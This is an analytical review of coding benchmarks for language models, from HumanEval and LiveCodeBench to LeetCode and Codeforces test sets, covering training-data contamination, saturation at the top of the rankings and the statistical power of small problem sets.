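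Some models also did far better on HumanEval+ than their other results suggested. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 59.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but 26.3% of the easy contest problems. Jain and colleagues found that such models were mostly open models with extra training on coding exercises, and suspected that this training had overfitted them to HumanEval's style. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both tests. A high HumanEval score could therefore reflect either general coding ability or narrow training on similar exercises.

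### GPT-4 on LeetCode and Codeforces

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave its LeetCode results by difficulty, together with those of its predecessor:

| LeetCode level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The easy and medium problems clearly separated the two models, but the hard ones did not. Three successes against none could easily be chance.

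The same report gave GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants. The easiest Codeforces problems are rated 800, and by the rating formula a solver at 392 would solve one about 9% of the time. AlphaCode had reached 1,238 a year earlier, but with thousands of chips generating programs throughout each contest, so the two ratings are weak evidence of which model was better at a single attempt. OpenAI's later o1-preview reached 1,258 in contests from December 2023 and 2024, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

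GPT-4 solved three quarters of easy LeetCode problems but did very poorly on the easiest Codeforces problems, and these results are hard to reconcile. LeetCode problems are generally easier, but GPT-4's training data may also have included many of them.

### How a test problem gets into the training data

Contest problems are on public websites, and contestants often post their solutions afterward. Companies train language models on large amounts of web text, so old problems end up in the training data with their solutions. A model may then reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. Removing the copies is difficult because a filter that looks for matching text will miss reworded problems.

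Li and colleagues took one solution to each training problem in CodeContests and submitted all of them, unchanged, to each validation problem. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the problems had been divided between training and validation at random, and none when all the training problems were older than the validation problems. The archives also overlapped with each other. Some of the CodeContests training problems are in the APPS test set, so training a model on CodeContests and testing it on APPS would contaminate the result.

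Splitting problems by date is a more reliable defence than filtering text. If a model's training data ends in September 2021, it can't contain a problem that first appeared in October. The researcher scores the model only on a time window of problems released after the cutoff. This method assumes that the company has given the correct date and that the contest did not reuse an old problem.

### GPT-4's drop after September 2021

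In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. They collected almost 5,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, submitted GPT-4's programs to the site, and compared its results on problems published before and after that month.

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved, up to September 2021 | Solved, from October 2021 |
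|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,100 | 1,683 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 1,821 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1,700 to 2,400 | 1,453 | 11.4% | 0% |

The fall is far too large to be due to chance. In the easiest group, the published percentages imply about 350 problems after the cutoff, which gives a standard error below two percentage points. Under the rating formula, solving 81% of problems rated around 950 corresponds to a rating of about 1,200, and solving 12% corresponds to about 600. The lower rating is much closer to OpenAI's 392.

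Huang and colleagues compared problems with the same ratings, which Codeforces derives from human results in each contest, so a general rise in difficulty should show up as higher ratings. Results from GPT-4-Turbo, a later version whose training data ran to April 2023, are stronger evidence that the newer problems weren't simply harder. On the easiest group of problems from between the two models' cutoff dates, it did better than GPT-4, but its score also fell after April 2023. Both models attempted the same problems, so harder problems can't explain why each model's score dropped after its own cutoff date.

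In another experiment, they deliberately contaminated two models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, by training them on 7,000 contest problems from before 2017, with about ten solutions to each. Both models improved significantly on Codeforces problems from before 2017, but neither improved on recent ones, particularly those after 2022. The training had taught them particular problems but very little about how to solve others.

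Contamination also distorted the ranking of models. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder 22.7%, a gap of about 50 points. On later easy problems the two models were nearly equal, at 11.5% and 12.5%.

Huang and colleagues went further and questioned whether GPT-4 could reason at all, but the evidence for that is weaker. GPT-4 still solved 11.5% of the new easy problems, and 16.2% when asked to explain its method before writing the program. Its score on the hardest problems stayed at zero with the same prompt, but those problems were too difficult for the test to detect a small improvement.

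### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench made the split by date a permanent feature of the test. Jain and colleagues collected problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held since May 2023 and recorded each problem's release date. Anyone can choose a time window and compare models only on problems that are new to all of them.

They also limited the difficulty on purpose. GPT-4's rating of 392 suggested that typical Codeforces problems would be useless for comparing the models of the day, because nearly all would score close to zero. So they chose contests for less experienced programmers and dropped the harder problems from them:

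| Site | Contests | Limit | Problems by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | weekly and biweekly | none | 235 |
| AtCoder | beginner contests only | 500 points | 267 |
| Codeforces | Divisions 3 and 4 | rated 1,300 | 9 |

That made 511 problems, of which 182 were easy, 206 medium and 123 hard. "Hard" here means a hard LeetCode problem, an AtCoder beginner problem worth 400 to 500 points, or a Codeforces problem rated above 1,000. Codeforces contributed few problems because even those in its lowest divisions were harder than the other sites' problems.

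AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, and Jain and colleagues used them. LeetCode doesn't, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs, some random and some designed to catch mistakes, and ran correct human solutions on the inputs to get the expected outputs. They limited each problem to fewer than 25 generated inputs, after finding that scores stopped changing much at around 20. They also searched the problem statements for keywords to find and exclude problems with several valid answers. Gao and colleagues later found four that the search had missed among the 100 problems they used.

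The test has three tasks besides writing programs: repairing a failed program, predicting what a given program will output, and predicting the right output for a given input. Models that did well on one task generally did well on the others, with correlations above 0.88. The task of predicting a program's output has 479 items, but they come from only 85 problems, so item counts in these tasks can be misleading.

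The main results cover the 349 problems released from September 2023 to May 2024. The average in the last column gives each difficulty level equal weight.

| Model | Easy (125) | Medium (136) | Hard (88) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 33.2% | 4.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 85.3% | 33.0% | 5.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.4% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.8% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
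| Llama 3 70B | 60.7% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

The limits on difficulty suited the models of 2024. The easy problems distinguished among the weaker models, and the medium ones separated GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo from the rest. Scores on the hard problems were still close to zero, with the best equivalent to solving four or five of 88. Limiting difficulty also lowers the level of ability at which later models reach the test's ceiling.

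The LiveCodeBench problem set kept growing. The conference version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 612 problems up to August 2024 and gives a few results on 713. Akhtar and colleagues listed the set with 1,000 problems in their 2026 study of saturation.

### How strong is LiveCodeBench's evidence of contamination?

Jain and colleagues reported that several models did much worse on LeetCode problems released after their training data ended. Scores dropped after August 2023 for DeepSeek's coding models and around November 2023 for GPT-4o, in both cases close to the model's cutoff date. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

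The published graph divides the LeetCode problems into two-month windows of about 40 problems each. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 8 points for one window and about 11 points for the difference between two windows. A model's score could therefore fall by 20 points from one window to the next by chance.

Each model had ten attempts at every problem, which reduces the noise from its random answers but not the noise from the choice of problems. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across problems, ten attempts bring the standard error down to about 5 points for a window and about 7 for the difference between two windows. The gain was probably smaller, because the models ran with a setting that makes repeated answers very similar.

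By this standard, some cases are much more convincing than others. The base version of DeepSeek's model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. LeetCode supplied about 18 problems a month, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all 18 only about once in 600 tries. Codestral's fall of 8.2 points is less convincing. It is about 1.9 standard errors for single attempts if the scores cover all three sites, and less if they cover only LeetCode.

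The evidence on Anthropic's Claude 3 models is weaker still. The 2025 version of the paper lists them among the models with a sharp drop, which in their case came after April 2024. But that is a year after the April 2023 cutoff date the paper gives for them, and they were released in March 2024. Elsewhere, the paper describes their scores as steady from month to month. With more than 50 models and about eight windows, a few large drops will appear by chance.

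The problems may also have changed, since LeetCode doesn't hold the difficulty of its contests constant. Jain and colleagues also added tests to some recent LeetCode problems, using ones that real submissions had failed on the site. Stricter tests on newer problems would lower every model's score, including the scores of models with no contamination.

Comparison with the other models is the best evidence against this objection. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended before the first problem in the set, and its scores on the same problems did not change much from month to month. If the LeetCode contests or tests had become much harder in the autumn of 2023, its scores should have dropped along with those of DeepSeek's models. Contamination is the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's models and probably for GPT-4o.

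On AtCoder problems, the same models did about equally well before and after their cutoff dates, with the possible exception of May and June 2023. This rules out the idea that models do worse on anything new. But AtCoder problems are public too, so contamination should have raised the older scores there as well. One possible reason for the difference between the two sites is that LeetCode solutions are much more common online, because so many people use LeetCode to prepare for job interviews, and a problem may have to appear many times in the training data before a model can reproduce the answer. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

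Zheng and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2025. They found that the ratings of three reasoning models fell sharply in recent contests, with o4-mini-high dropping from above 2,300 to around 1,900 and Gemini 2.5 Pro losing nearly 600 points. They suggested that problem setters had begun to write problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to discourage contestants from using the models to cheat. A drop after a cutoff date could then come from such problems. This can't account for GPT-4's fall, though, which began in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For any model released since then, testing on a time window may measure both effects at once.

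### What fresh problems cost

Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their windows were small, but said that they compare models by averaging over several months and all three sites, which gives a larger sample. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't help with the contamination evidence, which comes from single windows on one site and would be diluted by averaging.

Jain and colleagues also estimated the noise from the choice of problems by repeatedly drawing sets of 349 problems from the full collection and recomputing the scores, which varied by 1 to 2 points. The standard-error formula gives a similar figure, about 1.8 points for GPT-4o's average, so the model's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4-Turbo means very little. Jain and colleagues advised caution about small differences.

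The sample shrinks with each new model, because a later cutoff date leaves fewer problems. LiveCodeBench gained about 39 problems a month in its first year. If two models have true scores of 40% and 50% and are tested on separate problems with one attempt per problem, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 385 problems, or ten months of contests. Detecting a gap between 40% and 45% takes about 1,500 problems, or more than three years. Using the same problems for both models and allowing several attempts would shorten the wait, but a model is often out of date within a year.

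Jain and colleagues proposed collecting problems from more sites and writing a private set of similar ones. Both would add problems faster, but outsiders can't check a private set's problems or tests, so they would have to trust the people who run it.

### Rewording old problems

Some researchers have tried to detect memorisation without waiting for new problems. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, tested GPT-4o on 1,191 LeetCode questions, and it solved 63%. Among medium and hard questions, it did worse on the more recent ones. Four other models, including the older GPT-3.5, gave similar results on a smaller set of 90 questions. But Jo and colleagues compared scores by question number, not by each model's cutoff date, so this result alone can't show whether the decline came from contamination or a change in difficulty.

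Jo and colleagues then took 750 questions that GPT-4o had solved and had the model replace one, two or three important words in each with synonyms. A model that understands a question should still solve the reworded version. GPT-4o solved 93% of the questions with one word replaced and 91% with two or three replaced. The researchers concluded that the model relies on memory of particular wordings.

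The experiment doesn't support this, because the starting score was 100% only because they had kept just the questions that GPT-4o solved the first time. Some of those successes were lucky. If GPT-4o solves a question nine times in ten, it will fail one time in ten even with the wording unchanged. Asking the original questions again would have shown how much of the fall came from luck, but they report no such test. The number of replaced words also made little difference. GPT-4o solved 694 questions with one word replaced, 682 with two and 680 with three, whereas a model that depended on exact wording should have got steadily worse.

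Jo and colleagues did not test reasoning models. They argued that a long chain of reasoning would probably make little difference on LeetCode questions, but by the time their paper appeared in December 2025, reasoning models were already scoring close to the maximum on tests built from such questions.

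## From late 2024: reasoning models approach the top of LeetCode-type tests

GPT-4o and its rivals solved almost none of LiveCodeBench's hard problems in the spring of 2024. OpenAI released the full version of o1 that December. By September 2026, the best reasoning models solved nine in ten of all the benchmark's problems, and the differences between them had become too small to measure with a thousand problems.

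### Scores on LiveCodeBench

The longest series of scores from a single tester comes from Vals AI, which tested models on the benchmark until September 2026. Its final ranking has 143 entries and uses the sixth release of the problem set, which has over 1,000 problems.

| Model | Released | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 43.4% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.2% |
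| o3 | April 2025 | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by September 2026 | 90.5% |

Scores rose by 34 points in the four months from o1 to o3, and by less than 7 points in the next year and a half. The slowdown comes partly from the ceiling on scores, since the failure rate still fell by two fifths between o3 and Fable 5.1, from 16.1% to 9.5%. Grading errors may also explain some of the remaining failures. Gao and colleagues found that errors in LiveCodeBench's grader had lowered Fable 5's score by three points on 100 hard problems.

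The early part of the climb is less certain than the table suggests. In June 2025 Vals AI ranked o4-mini first, with about two thirds of all problems solved but only a third of the hard ones. The September 2026 ranking lists the same model at 82.2%, so the testing must have changed in some way. If Vals AI never reran o1 after the change, o1's 50% is too low, and it does look odd next to the 54.7% for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. In 2025 Vals AI also capped the length of some models' responses to reduce waiting times, which can cut off a reasoning model before it has written its program.

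The jump from ordinary models to reasoning models also appears outside this leaderboard. On the 256 LeetCode problems that Xia and colleagues gave to both kinds of model with the same settings, R1 beat GPT-4o by 30 points, or seven standard errors.

### How far apart the top models stand

Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 0.74 points, or seven or eight of the 1,000 problems. That is about half the standard error of the difference between two such scores, which is 1.3 points. Pairing the results by problem would help, but a lead of this size could pass the coin-toss test only if the two models disagreed on no more than about ten problems. Without pairing, Fable 5.1's score is not significantly above that of any of roughly the next ten models, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

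The first and fifth models are 1.9 points apart, which is 1.4 standard errors. In the earlier figures that Akhtar and colleagues used for their saturation index, the same gap was 3.9 points and fairly clear. It's now fair to call LiveCodeBench saturated at the top. Vals AI came to the same view and archived the benchmark, so it no longer runs new models on it.

Near the ceiling, cheaper models sometimes outrank more expensive ones. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, ranks above GPT-5.5, which costs over ten times as much to use. GPT-5.6 Terra beats the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 points. That gap is about two standard errors, so it may be luck, or it may come from something like output format or response length. Either way, their ranks are a poor basis for choosing between these models.

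Scores for the same model differ between testers by more than the gaps between the top models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a February report by the Chinese company StepFun on its model of that name, gives LiveCodeBench scores for several of the same rivals. StepFun used only problems from August 2024 to May 2025 and took some of the scores from the rivals' own reports or from outside testers.

| Model | StepFun's table | Vals AI |
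|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 75.4% | 81.8% |

Six of the seven models score one to four points higher in StepFun's table, and MiniMax M2.1 scores six points lower. Apart from MiniMax, the order is nearly the same in both columns, so the test still gives a rough ranking. But comparing one company's figure with another's could easily show a three-point lead that would disappear if the same company tested both models.

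LiveCodeBench works well enough for models below the top. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B trained further on 24,000 programming problems. The training raised its score from 60.8% to 67.9% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. With roughly 400 problems, the gain is about two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and probably more if they are compared problem by problem.

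### Newer LeetCode problems

LiveCodeBench has lost much of its main advantage, the freshness of its problems. The newest problems in the sixth release date from April 2025, so a model from the summer of 2026 may have trained on all of them. According to *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), the last three months of the release contain only 131 problems, 82 from AtCoder and 49 from LeetCode. Of the 131, 61 (47%) are hard, compared with 24% of the first 511 problems. If a model solves 90% of the 49 LeetCode problems, its score has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

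Some researchers have therefore tested models on newer LeetCode contests. For *FlagEval Findings Report*, the BAAI FlagEval Team (2025), from a research institute in Beijing, picked 36 problems from contests held since May 2025. Judging by the published percentages, the results cover only 34 or 35 of them: seven easy, 19 or 20 medium and eight hard. Each model had four attempts at every problem. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 89% on the easy problems, 76% on the medium ones and 56% on the hard ones, and o3 averaged 86%, 57% and 41%.

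Other results from the same test are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1 solved 43% of the easy problems, although an earlier version had solved 94% of the easy ones in Xia and colleagues' set. GPT-5 Mini solved 76% of all the problems at its high setting, 68% at low and 26% at medium. The team explains that some programs had the right logic but expected the input in the wrong format, such as numbers separated by spaces when the test supplied a Python list, and it counted these as failures to follow instructions. Several models solved exactly three of the seven easy problems on all four attempts, as one would expect if the input format of the other four problems caused the failures. Repeating the test can't reveal a fault that recurs on every attempt.

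When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the team ran the model once on its text problems, and it solved most of them. The team concluded that the set would be saturated, acknowledged that some problems might have leaked into the training data by then, and stopped updating the text part of the project.

Small models caught up soon afterwards. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a model with only three billion parameters. Its developers submitted its programs to LeetCode for five weekly contests, 484 to 488, and it solved 17 of the 20 problems. Weak tests and memorised solutions are unlikely explanations, because LeetCode's own hidden tests judged the programs and the contests were recent. But 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. The best of the three Qwen models that the developers also tested solved 13. Even if Nanbeige solved all of those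 13 and four more, four wins to none would not pass the coin-toss test, which needs six wins to none.

The most recent results come from Rua and colleagues, who finished their tests on 4 November 2026. LeetCode's own judge accepted all of GPT-6 Astra's easy and medium programs and 99% of its hard ones, with one attempt per problem in each language. The researchers kept the 33 problems at each level on which slow and fast programs differed most in running time. They did not select by release date, so many of the problems may have been in the models' training data, which leaves some doubt about what the scores mean. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier tests.

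*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that are saturated only for elite models from those on which most models score above 90%, which no longer separate levels of ability at all. Only one of the 143 entries in Vals AI's ranking is above 90%, although many of the others are old models. In the 99-problem LeetCode test, 12 of 13 models score above 90% overall, and those 13 include several cheap ones.

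### Why LeetCode problems give way

People who work on these tests give several reasons why LeetCode became easy for models. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

LeetCode's problems are mostly practice for job interviews. Xia and colleagues give a typical one, in which an evenly spaced list of numbers has lost a value somewhere between its first and last, and the solver must find it. If 5, 7, 11 and 13 remain, the complete list had five values averaging 9, the midpoint of 5 and 13, so it added up to 45. The remaining values add up to 36, so the missing number is 9. The list has at most 1,000 values, so a clumsy program that checks each gap in turn would also pass.

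Many of the problems also don't require a fast program. Rua and colleagues began with 1,973 public LeetCode problems and looked for ones on which a good program runs measurably faster than a poor one. Only 886 qualified, partly because accepted programs for the others ran too quickly or took nearly the same time as one another. This doesn't show that the problems' interview style makes them easy for models. Showing that would require comparing interview problems with contest problems of equal difficulty.

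Another explanation is that LeetCode draws on a known stock of techniques, such as binary search and dynamic programming (building the answer from stored answers to smaller cases). The site tags its problems with the techniques they need, though the solver in a test doesn't see the tags. A model that knows all the techniques only has to recognise which one applies. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from top competitions, provides some support. All the models its developers tested did well on basic algorithms and strings, where the patterns are familiar, and had trouble with highly abstract problems. Zheng and colleagues, who had medallists sort their test problems by type, found much the same. These results are decent evidence that models are good at applying standard techniques. LeetCode probably has an unusually large share of problems that call for such techniques, but neither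 group measured this.

LeetCode problems also have thousands of published solutions. Xia and colleagues found a correct program for every problem in their set in public GitHub repositories and checked each one on LeetCode. Several models' LiveCodeBench scores drop after their cutoff dates, which suggests that published solutions help models on old problems.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that models facing Codeforces problems tend to try to recall the source problem or reconstruct its code. Recasting the problems as stories, to push the model towards ordinary reasoning, slightly lowered scores on problems rated below 1,200 and substantially raised them on problems rated above 2,000. Recall may be good enough for easy problems and misleading for hard ones, though the paper attributes the small loss on easy problems to noise from the extra narrative. Published solutions can't fully explain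 LeetCode scores, because Nanbeige's 17 successes came on new problems.

The best-supported reason is that LeetCode's hardest problems are well below championship level. OpenAI rated GPT-4o at 808 on Codeforces, and the model solved 9 of the 86 hard problems (10.5%) in Xia and colleagues' test. Under the rating formula, a solver rated 808 would have that success rate on problems rated roughly 1,180. This estimate probably understates the difficulty of the typical hard problem, because a weak solver's few successes come from the easiest problems in the group.

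Results from a stronger model give a much higher estimate of the hard problems' difficulty. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2,116, and o4-mini solved half of the hard problems in the FlagEval test, which puts those problems at around 2,100. That estimate comes from eight problems, and format errors may have made them look harder than they were. The true difficulty is probably between the two estimates. Even 2,100 is far below 3,000, where Zheng and colleagues' Hard group begins.

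### LeetCodeDataset

Xia and colleagues' *LeetCodeDataset*, from April 2025, is a useful example because it is small enough to recount by hand. It contains 2,869 problems, over 90% of those that LeetCode offered in Python. It excludes problems that ask for several functions because they need special grading code. The 256 problems released after 1 July 2024 form the test set, and the roughly 2,600 older ones are for training.

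The researchers tested six models, with one attempt per problem. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved:

| Model | Easy (54) | Medium (116) | Hard (86) | All (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 (94%) | 80 (69%) | 36 (42%) | 167 (65.2%) |
| QwQ-Plus | 50 (93%) | 73 (63%) | 21 (24%) | 144 (56.3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 (87%) | 63 (54%) | 20 (23%) | 130 (50.8%) |
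| GPT-4o | 44 (81%) | 38 (33%) | 9 (10%) | 91 (35.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 (78%) | 37 (32%) | 12 (14%) | 91 (35.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 40 (74%) | 29 (25%) | 9 (10%) | 78 (30.5%) |

QwQ-Plus is a reasoning model, like R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length, but the researchers ran it with that mode switched off.

The easy problems were already close to useless for comparing the best models, since R1 and QwQ-Plus differed by one problem out of 54. But the set as a whole still left plenty of room for a better model to score higher, because R1 failed 50 of the 86 hard problems and 36 of the 116 medium ones.

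The leading models probably no longer have that room to improve. No late-2026 flagship seems to have a published score on these 256 problems. The nearest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's result on the other LeetCode set, where it failed about 1% of the hard programs. A model that solved 99% of the 256 would fail two or three, and a researcher would need about 765 problems to distinguish it from a model that solved 97%, with 80% power and without pairing. The set is still useful for weaker models. *ACES* (April 2026), a study of how to choose among a model's candidate programs, used it as a harder companion to HumanEval for models with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

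### What 256 problems can support

R1's lead over QwQ-Plus is 23 problems, or 9.0 points. Without pairing the results by problem, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, so the lead is 2.1 standard errors and barely passes the usual significance threshold. It would not pass after a correction for the 15 possible comparisons among the six models. Pairing would probably strengthen the evidence. For example, if 30% of the problems were solved by exactly one of the two models, the lead would be 2.7 standard errors. Xia and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't do the paired calculation.

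R1's 23-problem lead comes mostly from the hard problems, where it is ahead by 15. On the 170 easy and medium problems, it is ahead by eight. A ceiling effect on these easier problems means that the comparison between the two best models depends largely on the 86 hard ones.

The paper also breaks the scores down by topic, where the samples are very small. The most striking result is in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, where R1 solved 15 of 16 problems (93.8%) and QwQ-Plus solved 4 (25.0%). If somebody had chosen this comparison in advance, the gap would be far too large to attribute to luck. But the table covers 24 topics and 15 pairs of models, which makes 360 possible comparisons, and the largest of 360 gaps will always look impressive. It's reasonable to believe that R1 was better at combinatorics than QwQ-Plus, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, since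 the 95% intervals run from 70% to nearly 100% for R1 and from 7% to 52% for QwQ-Plus.

Xia and colleagues conclude from the same table that reasoning models do much better than others on dynamic programming, binary search and tree problems. R1 fits this claim well, solving 40 of the 57 dynamic-programming problems, compared with 6 for GPT-4o. But QwQ-Plus fits it poorly. It solved 8 of the 26 binary-search problems, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode. The table shows a strength of R1 more than of reasoning models in general, and it includes only 11 tree problems.

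The researchers looked for contamination by plotting scores month by month. With about 28 problems a month, a single month's score has a standard error of around nine points, so one model's curve would show very little. Their better argument is that the curves of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max rise and fall together, which suggests that the problems' difficulty changed. They add that GPT-4o's August 2024 version could hardly have seen problems released after July. That argument doesn't cover every model in the table, because some of the test problems were more than six months old when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025.

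### The claim that 2,600 examples match 110,000

Xia and colleagues also used the set to compare training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter coding model, separately on six collections of solved problems and tested each resulting model. Two of the collections consisted of their own 2,600 older LeetCode problems, one with solutions written by people and the other with solutions written by another model.

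| Training collection | Examples | HumanEval | Solved of the 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder Evol-Instruct | 111,100 | 77.4% | 35 (13.7%) |
| Magicoder OSS-Instruct | 75,100 | 73.8% | 33 (12.9%) |
| OpenThoughts | 19,900 | 77.4% | 42 (16.4%) |
| Open-R1 Codeforces | 9,500 | 79.9% | 34 (13.3%) |
| Older LeetCode, model-written | 2,600 | 79.9% | 32 (12.5%) |
| Older LeetCode, human-written | 2,600 | 55.5% | 28 (10.9%) |

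The paper concludes that 2,600 examples can match 110,000. On the LeetCode test, the small collection led to 32 solved problems and the large one to 35, a difference of 1.2 points with a 95% interval of about 5.8 points either way. The small collection could therefore truly be worse by seven points, which is more than half of its score, or better by almost five, so the test could have missed a large difference.

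The test set can hardly separate any two of the six scores. The best and worst, 42 and 28 problems, are 1.8 standard errors apart in an unpaired comparison. Reliably telling 12.5% from 16.4% would take about 1,270 problems, five times as many as the set has. The scores are also near the floor. The table omits the original model's score, so it doesn't show how much any of the training helped.

The other tests support the claim somewhat better. On HumanEval, the model trained on 2,600 examples solved 131 problems (79.9%) and the one trained on 111,100 solved 127 (77.4%). Results on two further tests are similarly close. Xia and colleagues say that the small collection did less well on hard benchmarks and probably teaches mainly basic skills. They can fairly claim that 2,600 well-chosen examples did about as well as 111,100 on simple exercises, but these data don't show whether they did as well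 on contest problems.

One solid finding is that training on solutions written by a model worked much better than training on solutions written by people, with scores of 79.9% and 55.5% on HumanEval, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The researchers attribute the difference to the human solutions having few comments and little reasoning.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that new LeetCode problems don't closely resemble old ones. If they did, a model trained on nearly all the old problems should have had an edge over the original model on the new ones, but the test detected none. The evidence is weak because the original model had probably already seen many of the old problems, and the interval doesn't rule out a modest edge.

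### Testing on the last 6 to 12 months

Xia and colleagues recommend testing models on problems from the past 6 to 12 months, to balance the bias from contaminated old problems against the variance of a small sample. At about 350 new problems a year, that gives a test of 175 to 350 problems.

| Window | Problems | Smallest gap detected from 50% | Smallest gap detected from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
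| 6 months | 175 | 15 points | 7 points |
| 12 months | 350 | 11 points | 5.5 points |

These gaps assume 80% power and unpaired comparisons. The compromise suited early 2025, when R1 led GPT-4o by 30 points and even the two reasoning models were 9 points apart, but it doesn't suit 2026, when the top five models on LiveCodeBench are within two points of each other.

The number of useful problems in the window also shrinks as models improve, because once they solve nearly all the easy and medium ones, only the hard ones provide information. The test set had 86 hard problems over nine months. At that rate, a year supplies about 115 and six months fewer than 60.

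Another weakness is that the rule counts back from the test date, not from the models' training cutoffs. A model whose training data ends three months before the test may have been trained on problems from the first half of a six-month window. Using only problems published after the latest cutoff would be safer but would often leave only a few dozen.

The mix of problems also changes over time. Hard problems make up 34% of the test set but only 23% of the older problems. With the older mix and the same results at each level, R1 would have scored about 69% instead of 65%. Scores could therefore drop by several points from one year to the next only because LeetCode published a larger share of hard problems. Reporting scores by level, as Xia and colleagues do, and testing all models on problems from the same period would avoid this.

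### StepFun's 53 Codeforces problems

To test its own model, StepFun instead used 53 problems from Codeforces Division 2 contests held between September 2024 and February 2025. Division 2 is for contestants rated below 2,100, so its problems are harder than most of LeetCode's but much easier than those in a championship.

Its engineers wrote their own hidden tests. They started with many small inputs, added large random ones, and then built awkward cases by studying programs that other contestants had broken during the real contests. They also generated inputs automatically until one exposed a failed program. To check the tests, they ran programs with known verdicts through them. All the accepted programs passed, and the tests caught 92.45% of the failed ones. That percentage matches 49 out of 53, so they probably used one failed program per problem, and the tests missed four.

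If the tests let through 7.5% of wrong programs in general, a model with a published score of 86.1% would have a true rate of about 85%, and one with 46.9% would have about 43%. The scores of the top models are therefore only slightly inflated, while those of weaker models are inflated more. The 7.5% is uncertain, since four out of 53 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 2% to 18%.

Each model wrote eight programs for every problem in each of three languages. For the ratings in the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of the eight C++ programs passed.

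| Model | C++ | Python | Java | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | 86.1% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 2,489 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 2,397 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 66.5% | 80.7% | 2,319 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 70.5% | 2,156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 2,100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67.9% | 60.4% | 58.5% | 1,976 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 59.0% | 46.4% | 58.0% | 1,869 |
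| MiMo-V2 Flash | 46.9% | 43.6% | 39.6% | 1,658 |

The test easily separates the top of this list from the bottom, but it doesn't separate the top three from each other. Step 3.5 Flash leads Gemini 3 Pro by 2.6 points in C++, which is less than one and a half problems, and the standard error of the difference is probably around five points. In Java, Step 3.5 Flash comes third. DeepSeek V3.2 solves 82% of the problems in C++ and 67% in Python, possibly because Python is slower and the doubled time limit doesn't fully compensate.

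StepFun's engineers also used this set during development. When they compared architectures, they based the coding score on this set and one other test. They report that reinforcement learning raised the C++ score by 6.1 points, or about three problems. A company that uses a test to make design choices will tend to do well on it. LiveCodeBench is the more independent comparison, and StepFun's own table lists its model there at 86.4%, behind both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

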